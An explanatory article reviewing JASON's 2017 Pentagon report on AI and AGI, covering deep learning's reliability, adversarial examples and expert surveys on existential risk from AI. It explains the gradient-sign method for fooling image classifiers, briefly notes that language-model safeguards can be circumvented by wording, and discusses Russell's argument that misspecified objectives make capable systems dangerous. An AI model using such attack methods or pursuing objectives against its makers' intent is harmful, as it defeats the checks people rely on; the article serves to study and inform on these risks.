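# The JASON advisory group's 2017 report on AI and AGI for the Pentagon

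## Who commissioned the study and who wrote it

JASON, an independent group of scientists, prepared *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), an unclassified report on the state of artificial intelligence (AI), for the US Department of Defense. The group concluded that deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, had transformed the field within a few years but was still immature in the qualities that military use demands, such as reliability. It saw no comparable revolution in artificial general intelligence (AGI), research aimed at machines that have long-term goals of their own and can do any intellectual task a person can, and advised the department to invest only modestly there.

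### JASON and its sponsor

JASON began in 1960, after the Soviet launch of Sputnik had persuaded American physicists and officials that a new generation of scientists should help the government with defense problems, as an older one had in the Second World War. The name comes from the hero of Greek myth and is not an acronym. The group has between 30 and 60 members, who choose their own successors. They are mainly theoretical physicists, but also include chemists, biologists, oceanographers, mathematicians and computer scientists. Members hold security clearances, and about half of their work is classified. The MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the federal government, administers the group.

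The members, known as Jasons, do most of their work in a summer study. According to a book review on the website Fourmilab, they work together for about six weeks and try to produce original results, whereas members of the usual advisory panel go to the Pentagon for a day or two and draft a summary. Sponsors bring problems to the Jasons, who decide which ones to take up. In Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*, Steven Aftergood, who wrote about government secrecy for the Federation of American Scientists, called JASON reports "purely advisory", though often influential. He said they exist only because the Defense Department asks and pays for them.

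That dependence nearly ended the group in 2002. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, had long been one of JASON's main sponsors and also passed on the money that other agencies paid it. When JASON refused to let DARPA pick three new members, DARPA cut its ties. After three months of uncertainty, the group was close to a contract with the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, according to Physics Today's *JASON Courts New Sponsor after DARPA Cancels Contract* (2002). This office, which planned and oversaw the department's whole science and technology program and ranked above DARPA, became JASON's new sponsor. In 2011 its head became the Assistant Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, whose office sponsored the AI study five years later. The request therefore came from the office that had rescued the group and on which its Pentagon work still depended (the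 department would end the contract in 2019). The panel still disagreed with the premise of the request.

### What the sponsor wanted

Stephen Welby, the Assistant Secretary in 2016, opened the briefings. David Han, the office's associate director for basic research in machine intelligence and robotics, arranged them, and JASON singles out his "considerable commitment to the study". The report's documentation page lists Robin Staffin as the responsible official, with an address for the office's basic research branch, but does not describe Staffin's role. Han seems to have done the most to bring the study about, though the report does not record who first proposed it.

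As far as the report gives a motive, it is the Third Offset Strategy. In Pentagon usage an "offset" is a technology that gives the United States an advantage its adversaries cannot easily match. Nuclear weapons were the first, precision-guided munitions the second. The third, a plan of the mid-2010s, was to come from autonomy and from closer teamwork between people and machines. Welby described five elements to the panel:

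- learning systems that act on their own, for instance where events move faster than human reactions
- decisions that people and machines make together
- machine assistance for people, especially in combat
- cooperation between crewed and uncrewed vehicles
- networked autonomous weapons that can operate through cyber and electronic attack

The panel accepted that AI mattered to all five items. It expected existing lines of basic research to supply the enabling technologies for each, and said that none of the items depended on advances in AGI.

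The sponsor's statement of work, which the panel reprinted in an appendix, starts from almost the opposite position. It first lists successes in robotics, such as marine survey robots, self-driving cars, household vacuum cleaners and planetary probes. It says these machines do reasonably well in structured, narrow settings but cope badly with the open and uncertain environments that matter most to the military. It concludes that to build robust and versatile agents, "we must develop the science base for general machine intelligence". It does not discuss whether better specialized systems might be enough.

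The sponsor then asked four questions. The first two were whether the breakthroughs needed for machines to acquire knowledge in a general way had already happened, and whether there had been enough progress on reasoning and planning in large, partly unknown domains. The third was whether cognitive neuroscientists understood social cognition well enough to help designers build systems that users would trust and that could represent users' goals. Finally, the sponsor referred to a 2015 open letter on the risks of AI, signed by many leading researchers, and asked whether anyone could verify that intelligent agents would do what their makers wanted. The panel's replies were mostly negative and fill little more than a page of the appendix.

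### What the panel wrote about instead

In its introduction, the panel said it was writing for readers with a technical background but no training in computer science. It restated its task as describing the technologies behind the recent advances in AI, explaining how they "may relate (or may not relate)" to AGI, and saying what special role the department might have in supporting basic research. This differs from the task the sponsor set, or at least puts the priorities in a different order. The sponsor's text does not mention neural networks or deep learning, and uses an older idea of intelligence, in which a machine acquires knowledge, represents it explicitly and reasons over it. In the report, chapters on how deep learning works, why it is hard to engineer and what hardware it needs take up well over half of the main text. AGI has no chapter of its own, and the panel treated it as a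 small component of one subfield, knowledge representation and reasoning.

The report doesn't explain how the emphasis shifted. The panel may have settled the change with Han in conversation, or it may have followed its habit of choosing its own problem. Either way, the state of the field in 2016 was reason enough. The essential ideas behind neural networks were in place by the 1980s, but according to the panel, for more than twenty years they lacked large sets of labeled examples and hardware fast enough to learn from them. Graphics processors, chips designed to draw images on screens, provided the speed. In 2012 the network AlexNet, trained on such chips, won the ImageNet image-recognition competition, and deep networks then spread through computer vision. Speech recognition improved as steeply, with Google's error rate on single words falling from 23 percent to 8 percent between 2013 and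 2015. A survey that kept to the sponsor's terms would have left out most of these developments.

A neural network is a large mathematical function built from simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs x₁, x₂ and so on by weights w₁, w₂ and so on, adds the results and a constant b, and applies a simple nonlinear function f to the sum, such as one that turns every negative number into zero. Its output, f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), becomes an input to the next layer. A "deep" network has many layers. The first receives the raw data, such as the pixels of a photograph, and the last gives the answer, such as a probability for each kind of animal. Nobody writes rules to connect the two. What the network can do depends on its weights, often millions of them, and training is the search for good values. Training usually requires labeled data, which pairs inputs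 with the right answers, such as photographs of animals with the animals' names. It starts from random weights. The computer runs an example through the network, measures the error E between the output and the label, and then works backward through the layers to calculate how E would change if each weight changed a little. This step is called back-propagation. Every weight then changes by a small amount, −η ∂E/∂w, in the direction that reduces the error, where η sets the size of the step. The process repeats, often over millions of examples and many passes through the data. Engineers keep some labeled examples out of training and use them at the end to test whether the network works on new inputs.

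### The evidence the panel heard

Seventeen people briefed the panel on 27 and 28 June and 6 July 2016. Nine came from universities. Seven worked for the government: Welby and Han, and officials or scientists from DARPA, the National Science Foundation and the research organizations of the Army, Navy and Air Force. Peter Norvig of Google was the only speaker from industry. The panel also reported several full days of discussion in addition to the talks.

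Judging by their titles, the talks suited the sponsor's subject better than the one the panel ended up with. Han spoke on "JASON Study on Artificial General Intelligence". Six other talks had general or human-level intelligence in the title, including John Laird's on cognitive architectures, which are designs for a complete mind built from parts such as memory and reasoning, and Stuart Russell's on the prospects for general intelligence. Only the title of the talk by Honglak Lee of the University of Michigan mentioned deep learning, and it also mentioned general intelligence. Titles are a rough guide to what speakers say, but it is hard to argue that the panel neglected AGI because nobody came to speak for it. For its technical account of deep learning, the panel drew heavily on two textbooks, one by Michael Nielsen and one by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville.

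All the briefings were unclassified, and the study covered only basic research, which the Pentagon's budget calls 6.1 research. The panel heard nothing about systems the department was developing or had already scheduled for purchase. This mattered less for the survey of the science, because so much AI research was published openly and the speakers included some of the people best placed to explain it. But it weakened the report's discussion of the department itself, because the panel could reason about what military AI would need but could not compare that with what the Pentagon was building. When the panel discusses autonomous military vehicles, for example, it argues from civilian experience with self-driving cars.

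Motherboard wondered whether the military might have a secret AGI program years ahead of public research. Unclassified briefings could not have ruled that out, but neither the report nor the article contains any evidence of one.

The shortage of speakers from industry seems to deserve more attention than the secrecy. The panel itself found that, increasingly, only large organizations with big labeled data sets and many graphics processors could do research at the frontier, yet it heard from only one person at one such organization. DeepMind, the Google subsidiary whose AlphaGo program had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, sent no speaker. The panel therefore had little information about what the leading companies had not yet published or what they expected to achieve next.

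### Authorship

The author field on the documentation page is blank, and the report names no member of JASON as a participant. Aftergood's newsletter, Secrecy News, brought the study to public notice on 11 January 2017 in *Artificial Intelligence "Jolted" by Success*, which attributed it only to "the JASONs".

The report names Richard Potember of MITRE and the people who briefed JASON, but it does not identify any of them as authors. The cover lists Potember only as a contact, with an email address, though Motherboard described Potember as a scientist listed on the report. Neither Potember nor MITRE answered Motherboard's questions. JASON acknowledges that the briefers' views shaped its perspective but states that they are "in no way responsible" for the findings and recommendations. The disclaimer is especially relevant to Russell, who had publicly warned about the dangers of advanced AI,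 because the report gives such warnings little consideration.

William Press, a physicist turned computational biologist, could plausibly have helped write the study, but the public record does not confirm that he did. In a CV, Press (2025) lists membership of JASON since 1977 and the chair from 1995 to 1998, but no AI study. The catalog abstract of the *Oral history interview with William H. Press* (2020) mentions a long association with the group but not the study. The bibliographic entry *William H. Press* lists "Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030", a report by a panel of prominent AI researchers that JASON quotes in support of its view of AGI. JASON's appendix on back-propagation also cites *Numerical Recipes*, a textbook of scientific computing that Press co-wrote. Both links are circumstantial and weak, because the 2030 report was an obvious source to quote in 2016 and many scientists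 own *Numerical Recipes*.

The report doesn't name the panel's members, so readers can't tell how many had worked on AI. Someone involved knew the hardware well, since that chapter covers details such as what fraction of a network's connections a designer can remove without losing accuracy. But there is no way to tell whether the people who assessed AGI knew that subject equally well.

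## Why the report judged deep learning hard to make reliable

JASON found that deep learning networks had already passed typical human performance at recognizing faces, detecting objects and understanding speech. But it had reservations about what it called the "ilities", engineering qualities such as reliability, maintainability, accountability, verifiability and resistance to attack. Commercial products can often do without some of these, because a photo service that mislabels a few pictures does little harm, but military systems have less room for error. The panel thought this weakness could block the Defense Department's use of deep learning, especially in lethal weapons, where someone has to be accountable for mistakes.

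### Craft, commerce and engineering

The panel borrowed a scheme from software engineering to describe how far the field had come. Shaw (1990), in *Prospects for an engineering discipline of software*, concluded that software engineering was not yet a true engineering discipline but could become one. In Shaw's scheme, a technology begins as a craft practiced by virtuosos and talented amateurs. Once people can sell the product, they work out procedures for making it, mostly by trial and error. Professional engineering comes last, when science lets trained people predict how a design will behave before they build it.

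This can be slow, as the history of bridges shows. According to Shaw's later lecture slides, *Progress toward an Engineering Discipline of Software*, Roman builders learned from collapses and repairs and did not use mathematics to determine a bridge's size or shape. Builders in the Renaissance and the Industrial Revolution had rules of thumb about proportions. Good theories of forces and materials existed by about 1700, but formal analysis of a whole bridge came only around 1850.

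JASON placed deep learning early in the commercial stage. The panel was encouraged that writing compilers (programs that translate code into machine instructions) had gone from an art to a rigorous discipline. Shaw was less sure about software as a whole, still questioning in the slides whether it is "engineering" yet and listing failures such as a faulty update that destroyed an X-ray satellite. So the panel was holding deep learning to a standard that ordinary software may not meet either.

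The report attributes part of the problem to the field's immaturity, which time and money could fix, and the panel recommended that the department help build a discipline of AI engineering. But chapter 4 also suggests that the nature of deep networks may make the "ilities", such as reliability, intrinsically hard to achieve.

The panel considered the programs that train and run a network to be ordinary software, which engineers can develop by the usual methods if they make the effort. But a network also has millions or billions of learned parameters, whose values depend on the training data, the order in which the computer processes the data, and the training algorithm. Two networks trained differently for the same job will have different parameters and will probably disagree on unusual inputs. Nobody can tell how a network works by reading its parameters. The panel concluded that "the response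 of the network to all possible inputs is unknowable", which leaves engineers with no systematic way to verify the network.

"Unknowable" is too strong. Anyone can run a network on a given input and see the output. Nobody can run it on every input, but that is true of most ordinary programs too. A programmer can often read an ordinary program's code and reason about a whole class of inputs at once, whereas a list of weights gives very little to reason from. This is a serious difficulty with present methods of analysis, but the panel needed something more to show that it might be permanent.

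### The panda and the gibbon

The panel turned to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly, often invisibly to people, so that a trained model misclassifies them. Its illustration comes from a 2014 paper by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* used GoogLeNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition that year. Given a photograph of a panda, GoogLeNet assigned the label "panda" a probability of 57.7 percent. The researchers then added a pattern that looks like colored noise, multiplied by 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary digital image can record. People see the same panda in the new picture, but GoogLeNet classified it as a gibbon, with a probability of 99.3 percent.

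The method is training turned around. Instead of adjusting the weights to reduce the error E, the computer leaves them fixed. It calculates how E would change if each pixel value changed a little, and moves every value by the same small amount ε in whichever direction increases E:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∂E/∂x)

The formula for the added pattern only pushes the image away from the correct label, "panda," without targeting any other label. The classifier happened to label the resulting image "gibbon," but JASON described the pattern as the most direct route from the panda region to the gibbon region.

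A much simpler classifier shows why such tiny changes can matter. Suppose that it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "panda" if the sum is positive. A color image of 1000 by 1000 pixels, the size JASON used to explain the geometry, has 3 million inputs. Let every weight have a size of 0.01, some positive and some negative. If an attacker moves each input by 0.007 in the direction that lowers the sum, the changes all add up:

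3,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.007 = 210

If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift is only

√3,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.007 ≈ 0.12

The two altered pictures differ from the original by the same amount at every pixel, yet one change affects the sum about 1,700 times as much as the other. The larger effect is also much bigger than the original sum, which is typically around 17 if the inputs are about 1 in size and the signs of the weights are unrelated to the picture. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a formula for the change per input that turns the sum into its exact negative. It is twice the sum's size divided by the total size of all the weights, which here is about 0.001, well below the 0.007 in the panda example.

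### Geometry or linearity

JASON explained the panda misclassification differently. Most possible images look like noise, and those that show animals occupy tiny, intricately shaped regions of the space of all images. In millions of dimensions, the panel wrote, "there will always be pockets which are misclassified". People picture compact regions with clear borders because their intuition comes from two or three dimensions.

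Goodfellow and colleagues, whose paper supplied the panda, rejected this explanation. They argued that networks fail because they are too close to linear, much like the simple classifier above. Designers choose nearly linear components because they are easy to train, but small changes to the input then add up. When the researchers moved an image further in an adversarial direction, the wrong answer persisted over a wide range, which one would not expect if the errors lay in isolated pockets. Their explanation also accounts for why an image made to fool one network often fools another. The researchers took examples that had fooled a deep network and gave them to a simple linear-style classifier. When both were wrong, the two chose the same wrong label 84.6 percent of the time. JASON cited the paper for its panda image but did not mention that the paper's explanation was nearly the opposite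 of the panel's own.

This was a real omission, because *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), which appeared the summer the panel met, described the linear explanation as generally accepted, though it proposed a rival. But the linear explanation has not held up especially well either. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it directly and found that networks depart significantly from linearity even very close to an input, and more so in the adversarial direction than in random ones.

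Goodfellow later helped to develop a geometric account in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), which studied a simple artificial data set with many dimensions. The paper proved that, for this data set, a model's error rate limits how far the average input can be from the nearest mistake. Even a model that is almost always right therefore has mistakes close to most inputs. This account is closer to the panel's view, except that high dimension alone was enough to produce the effect, without the intricate shapes that impressed JASON.

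Neither account proves that reliable networks are impossible, but whether the problem is intrinsic depends on which one is right. If near-linearity causes the weakness, it comes from a design choice, and better training methods might remove it. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that a network with at least one hidden layer can in principle represent a function that resists these attacks, though they also said the model families in use might be "intrinsically flawed". If the result on the artificial data set carries over to real images, the weakness would affect any classifier that makes some errors, neural or not, and only a very low error rate would remove it.

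Early experiments with defenses gave mixed results. Goodfellow and colleagues used adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to a network's training data, to cut the error rate on adversarial pictures of handwritten digits from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. When the network was still wrong, it gave its answer an average probability of 81.4 percent. Combining twelve networks hardly helped, with an error rate of 91.1 percent. JASON was more careful in its formal findings than in chapter 4, calling deep networks "immature" in the "ilities" without repeating the suggestion that the difficulty is intrinsic.

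### The shortage of labeled data

The panel also stressed a practical limit, the lack of large labeled data sets, which it thought was perhaps the biggest obstacle to using deep learning for a new purpose. ImageNet's competition set has 1.2 million labeled images, while a military user who wants to identify a rare vehicle may have a few hundred.

JASON described several ways around the need for large labeled datasets. In transfer learning, engineers train a network on a large public collection, keep the layers that detect general visual features, and retrain only the last few on the small set available for the new task. The panel advised the department to use this method, which was already standard in computer vision. Engineers can also crop, mirror, warp and recolor each picture, which by the panel's count can turn one image into 1,250, though all of them show the same object. Reinforcement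 learning needs no labels, because the program tries out actions, usually in a simulation, and learns which ones raise a score. Google DeepMind had used it on 49 Atari games and beaten human players at about half of them. Unlike games, most military tasks don't come with a simulator or a score.

The panel had particular hopes for generative Bayesian models. In these models, people express what they already know about how the data arise as probabilities, and the computer infers the likely causes of an observation. One such model, which built handwritten characters out of pen strokes, could learn a new character from a single example.

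The panel's defense example was NET-VISA, a program that finds earthquakes and explosions in signals from the stations that monitor the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. In *NET-VISA*, Arora, Russell and Sudderth modeled how often such events happen, where they happen, how their waves travel, and how likely each station is to detect them. They spread one-thousandth of the probability for an event's location evenly over the globe, to allow for explosions in places without earthquakes. Given the recorded signals y, the program looks for the set of events X that maximizes P(X) × P(y | X), the probability of those events times the probability that they would produce those signals. Because the model includes each station's chance of detecting an event, a station that detects nothing also provides evidence.

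Arora and colleagues found that, over seven days of data, NET-VISA missed 60 percent fewer seismic events of all kinds than the existing automated system, judged against the human analysts' own list. JASON misreported this as a predicted reduction of about 60 percent in missed nuclear events, compared with an earlier system that depended on human labor. Analysts at the treaty's data center have used NET-VISA since 2018 to find events that the older software misses, and Shashkin (2025) described further improvements in *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA*. But the 60 percent figure is weak evidence about how well the program detects nuclear tests, which are extremely rare, and no evidence that Bayesian models are more reliable than deep networks, because the researchers did not compare the two.

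Self-supervised training, in which the labels come from the data itself, did far more than any of these methods to ease the shortage of labeled data. The panel described it but did not foresee how important it would be. In its section on small data sets, JASON explained that a network can learn language by reading a sentence one word at a time, with the next word as the correct answer. Autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their own input, also need no human labels. In its findings, the panel said that autoencoders can replace labeled data "in special cases" but did not mention next-word prediction, which is now the first stage in training large language models. The need for labels stopped being a general limit on deep learning within a few years of the report, although developers still use human judgments and scored tasks in later stages of training, and a user with little data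 of any kind still has a problem.

### Networks under supervision

The panel's own answer to unreliability was the hybrid architecture, in which a neural network is one component among others. AlphaGo, for instance, used networks to evaluate positions and a conventional search to explore possible moves. JASON imagined other components supervising the network, so that engineers could apply normal verification and validation to the system as a whole. (Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation that it does what its users need.)

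This works where ordinary software can recognize a wrong answer. Mathematics is close to the ideal case. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions AI-assisted, formally verified work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A proof checker tests every step of such a proof, so the network that found it doesn't need to be reliable. Recognizing a panda is close to the opposite extreme, because a program that could check the answer would make the network unnecessary.

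### Testing and self-driving cars

Where no such checker exists, the department has to rely on testing, the subject of much of the report's chapter 7. JASON pointed out that training and test data may not resemble the conditions in which the system will operate, and that some errors do far more damage than others. Companies had found it very hard to anticipate all the damaging ones. The panel therefore wanted requirements to include error rates, and wanted testers to "probe outside the boundary of expected behavior". It also wanted systems that the department could change quickly once in service.

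The panda calculation supports this advice. A tester who adds random noise to images will see almost no effect and may conclude that the network is robust, but an attacker can choose the direction of an equally small change to make the network misclassify an image. Goodfellow and colleagues found that networks trained on randomly altered digits still misclassified between 86 and 90 percent of adversarial ones.

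The report's executive summary and chapter 7 conflict on self-driving vehicles. The summary says that deep learning has made these vehicles practical and that they are "now limited less by technology than by policy". In chapter 7, JASON says that after millions of hours on the road their performance was only becoming acceptable in benign environments, and that snow, old lane markings next to new ones, careless children and windblown garbage cans could still cause problems. It expected autonomous military ground vehicles to take at least a decade of difficult work and thought driver assistance more likely than full autonomy. Even a convoy with a driver only in the first truck would need a plan for a traffic light that changed when only some of the trucks had passed.

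Chapter 7 is more believable than the summary because only it gives reasons. It also fits what happened next. Waymo, Google's former self-driving car project, did not open a driverless taxi service to the general public until October 2020, in Phoenix, and then expanded slowly to other cities. Regulators affected the pace in some places, but Arizona's rules were permissive from early on, so policy can't explain most of the delay there.

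### Reliability in 2026

Small perturbations can still fool image classifiers, and adversarial training is still a standard defense, though in stronger forms than in 2014. Language models have a related weakness, since users can word requests to get past their safeguards. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a network's behavior from its internal workings, has weakened the panel's claim that the coefficients are impossible to understand. Researchers can now find internal patterns that correspond to recognizable concepts and sometimes change a model's behavior by altering them. They cannot yet fully explain how a large model reaches its answers, which verification in the panel's sense would require.

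The best recent evidence on everyday reliability comes from a test with no attacker. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. One question asks how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8 percent when the researchers required consistent success across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text.

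The researchers built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so it concentrates on known weak spots. Random errors alone would also produce a drop of about this size. A model that is right 97 percent of the time, with errors at random, gives four right answers in a row only about 89 percent of the time. That is still a problem for engineers, because a system in service has to be right thousands of times in a row. The result supports the panel's practical concern more than its theory, because the researchers didn't have to search a space of millions of dimensions to find the failures.

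Consistency also varies considerably between models. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reports repeated runs of two OpenAI models on 25 engineering problems. Their first-run scores did not differ significantly. But GPT-6-Astra solved all 25 problems in all three runs, while GPT-6-Sol solved only 16 of them in all three. Twenty-five problems are too few to certify a system for military use, but such a wide gap between two deep networks suggests that much of the unreliability comes from how developers build and train a particular model.

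## Why the report judged AGI distant, and how that has held up

JASON doubted that the new networks were reliable or that they would lead to general intelligence. The panel wrote that "there are no present signs of any corresponding revolution in AGI", and that for the Defense Department AGI was "at most a small part of AI's relevance". Both statements describe the field as it stood in 2016. The panel set no date for AGI and did not call it impossible, but it tentatively predicted that the technologies behind the boom "may impact AGI only modestly". That prediction has held up much less well than the panel's description of the field in 2016.

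The panel defined AGI as a machine that can sustain long-term goals and intent, "or, more generally", one that can do any intellectual task a person can. It took the second definition from Wikipedia. Something could meet either definition without meeting the other. For example, a machine might do every office job on request without having any aims of its own, and a crow has lasting aims but can't do algebra. The panel moved between the two definitions without saying so, and several of its arguments work for only one of them.

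### The answers to the sponsor

The panel answered the sponsor's four questions in an appendix. It replied "Generally speaking, no" to the first, which was about breakthroughs in acquiring knowledge. The panel said progress had been enormous but continued "in a domain specific manner".

The second answer, on reasoning and planning in large, partly unknown domains, was more positive. The panel said that deep learning worked in some open domains, most notably for self-driving vehicles in cities, but that this success did not come from elements of general intelligence.

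The third question had two parts. The panel answered only "No" when asked whether neuroscience could yet help designers earn users' trust. It saw considerable potential in systems that represent their users' goals and plans, and referred the sponsor to its discussion of the "ilities".

The last question was about checking that agents do what their makers want. The panel replied that verification was immature and that the department could help improve it. The panel thus treated the 2015 open letter, which had prompted the question, as a request for better engineering. That is a fair reading of part of the letter, but the reply doesn't address what would happen if the engineering failed in a very capable system.

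### Domains, games and the tip bag

The claim that progress was domain-specific was true of the systems of 2016. A network that recognized faces could not translate French, and the panel noted that an expert in computer vision might know little about language processing. But the method was much more general than any single system yet built with it. The same kind of network, trained in the same way, had come to dominate both vision and speech within a few years. The report's own evidence showed signs of this generality. The panel recommended transfer learning, which relies on it, and reported that deep learning had arguably displaced most of the field's older approaches.

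The panel put more weight on the history of games. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, at chess, a game people had thought required subtle human strategy. It did so with modest chess knowledge and a very fast search. That summer a New York Times article said that Go was different, and that a computer beating a human Go champion would be a sign of AI becoming "as good as the real thing". AlphaGo won in 2016 by combining deep networks, search and reinforcement learning, and the panel did not see this as a breakthrough in general cognition.

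This is a good argument against inferring general intelligence from success at one hard task, but a weaker one for thinking that general intelligence is far away. If machines without "general cognition" keep mastering such tasks, then perhaps they can do most of what people do without it, and the department can infer little from its absence about what they will be able to do. The comparison also obscures the fact that Deep Blue's builders wrote its chess knowledge by hand, whereas AlphaGo learned to evaluate positions. In December 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which used one learning algorithm to master chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from their rules alone, though it still needed separate training for each game.

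The panel added in its findings that AI successes keep shifting the boundary between AI and AGI "and will continue to". This is an accurate observation about how people talk, but it is a nearly circular reason to expect little from AGI. If people reclassify every new ability as ordinary AI once a machine has it, no advance can ever count as progress in AGI.

A passage in the chapter on deep learning handles the boundary between AI and AGI better. In its example of a street scene with an accordion player, vision systems could outline the people, estimate their poses and work out who was playing, but could not discuss whether a passerby would put money into the player's tip bag. The panel saw "no clear, bright line" between these abilities, and thought it "by no means impossible" that deep learning could plausibly discuss the question, given a data set that covered enough human activity. This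 was probably the best forecast in the report. Models that accept both pictures and text now routinely discuss such questions, although they still make perceptual mistakes. The passage is hard to reconcile with the expectation that deep learning would affect AGI only modestly, since the panel chose the tip bag as an example of something people might think required AGI.

### Autonomous weapons

The panel also argued that the word "autonomy" has two quite different meanings. One is freedom of will or action, as in people. The other is the ability to follow rules, possibly complex ones, in response to sensor data, which is closer to "automatic". The panel's examples of military autonomy included the X-47B, an uncrewed Navy aircraft that could land on a carrier, and the SGR-A1, a South Korean robot sentry that asks for a password and can shoot someone who gives the wrong one. The panel called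 such systems "not even a small step" towards machines that set their own goals.

This is clearly correct for a sentry with a password, and it was useful advice to a department whose vocabulary could mislead the public. But it has little bearing on deep learning, because nobody writes the rules that a trained network follows, as the panel explained at length elsewhere. A system can also do more than follow rules without having free will. Today's AI agents receive a goal from a person and then choose their own intermediate steps, sometimes for hours, which fits neither of the panel's meanings.

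### "At best uninformed"

The report's most quoted sentence says that to most computer scientists, the claimed existential threats from AI "seem at best uninformed". The panel cited no survey to support this claim. It mentioned the 2015 open letter, but named only Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk among the signers, neither of whom is a computer scientist. The sponsor's statement of work had said that many leading AI researchers shared the letter's concerns.

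As support, JASON quoted "Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030", in which Stanford University's AI100 study panel saw no reason to fear that AI was "an imminent threat to humankind". The AI100 panel thought machines with lasting goals of their own were unlikely in the near future. This is evidence of expert opinion about timing, but it doesn't show that those who worried about a later threat were uninformed.

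Müller and Bostrom (2016) had already reported, in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, that the experts they surveyed put the chance of a "bad" or "extremely bad" outcome from human-level machine intelligence at about one in three. A "bad" outcome can be much less severe than extinction, so this does not refute the panel, but it should have made the panel more careful.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) provided a better test by surveying 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The survey closed on 28 June 2016, the second day of JASON's briefings, too late for the panel to use. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that the long-run effect of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people would be "Extremely Bad (e.g., human extinction)".

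The researchers also showed respondents an excerpt from an argument by Stuart Russell, who briefed JASON a week after the survey closed. Russell had argued that a machine told to maximize some objective will often push anything the objective leaves out to an extreme, which is dangerous if people care about what was left out. Respondents judged whether this pointed at an important problem:

| Answer | Share |
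|---|---|
| Not a real problem | 11% |
| Not an important problem | 19% |
| Moderately important | 31% |
| Important | 34% |
| Among the most important in the field | 5% |

Seventy percent thought the problem at least moderately important, which is very far from calling such concerns "at best uninformed". But 63 percent said that working on it at the time was less valuable than working on other problems in the field. The survey would have supported a statement by JASON that most researchers considered the danger real but not urgent. The panel may have been referring to computer scientists in general, or only to the more dramatic public warnings, but it offered no evidence about either.

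In later surveys, researchers' answers varied with how the question was asked. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. Depending on the wording, between 37.8 and 51.4 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. On one version of the question, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median was again 5 percent, but the mean was 16.2 percent because some respondents gave much higher numbers. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions never specified how extinction would happen.

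The most recent large survey looks more favorable to JASON. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analyzed 4,260 responses from mid-2024. When asked what worried them most, only 3 percent of respondents named existential risk, and another 4 percent named alignment and control. The most common answer was malicious use, at 10.6 percent. The researchers present this as a corrective to the focus on extinction, but the result is compatible with both surveys by Grace's teams, because someone who gives extinction a 5 percent chance can still worry more about fraud next year. Only 7.6 percent of the people invited took part, compared with 21 percent in 2016.

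Some of the experts may also be "uninformed." *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts.

### Russell's dissent

Two months before the JASON report came out, Russell publicly argued against the same reasoning in response to an article by Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who helped write the AI100 report. Etzioni had asked experts when superintelligence would arrive. When 67.5 percent said it would take more than 25 years, he concluded that few believed AI was a threat to humanity. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, pointed out that Etzioni had not asked about threats at all. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey.

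They mainly argued that a danger can deserve work now without being imminent, and they compared AI with climate change. They said the risk came from the "unpredictability and potential irreversibility" of a system more intelligent than the people who specified its objectives. Such a system could be dangerous without a will of its own, so the panel's distinction between automatic and truly autonomous machines does not refute their argument. They also recalled that Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This example doesn't show that AGI is near, but it is a fair warning against assuming that a breakthrough is distant because no progress is visible.

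In his reply, Etzioni conceded little on the central question. He agreed that scientists should assess the risk with data and that the media had misrepresented the debate, and said that "time will tell" on the rest. JASON's passage has the same gap as Etzioni's article. JASON dismissed people on the grounds that no threat was imminent, but most of them had not said it was.

Gregory Allen and Taniel Chan were more open to the possibility in their report for the director of IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm. According to The Washington Times (2017), they described general AI as a "potentially existential threat to humanity" but called the hypothesis speculative.

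### What the press made of it

Press coverage presented the panel's sentence about expert opinion as a finding about AI itself. Motherboard claimed in its headline that AI "won't threaten humanity", and ITPro went further with the headline *US scientists rule out AI as a threat to humanity*, although JASON had not ruled this out. Motherboard also gave drones as an example of the existential threats that the panel dismissed, but the report treated confusing drones with killer robots as a separate misunderstanding. The article suggested that human-like autonomy might be impossible, which was the view of Andrew Owen Martin, an analyst it interviewed, who compared AGI to digging a tunnel to the moon. The panel had said only that AGI was not advancing quickly.

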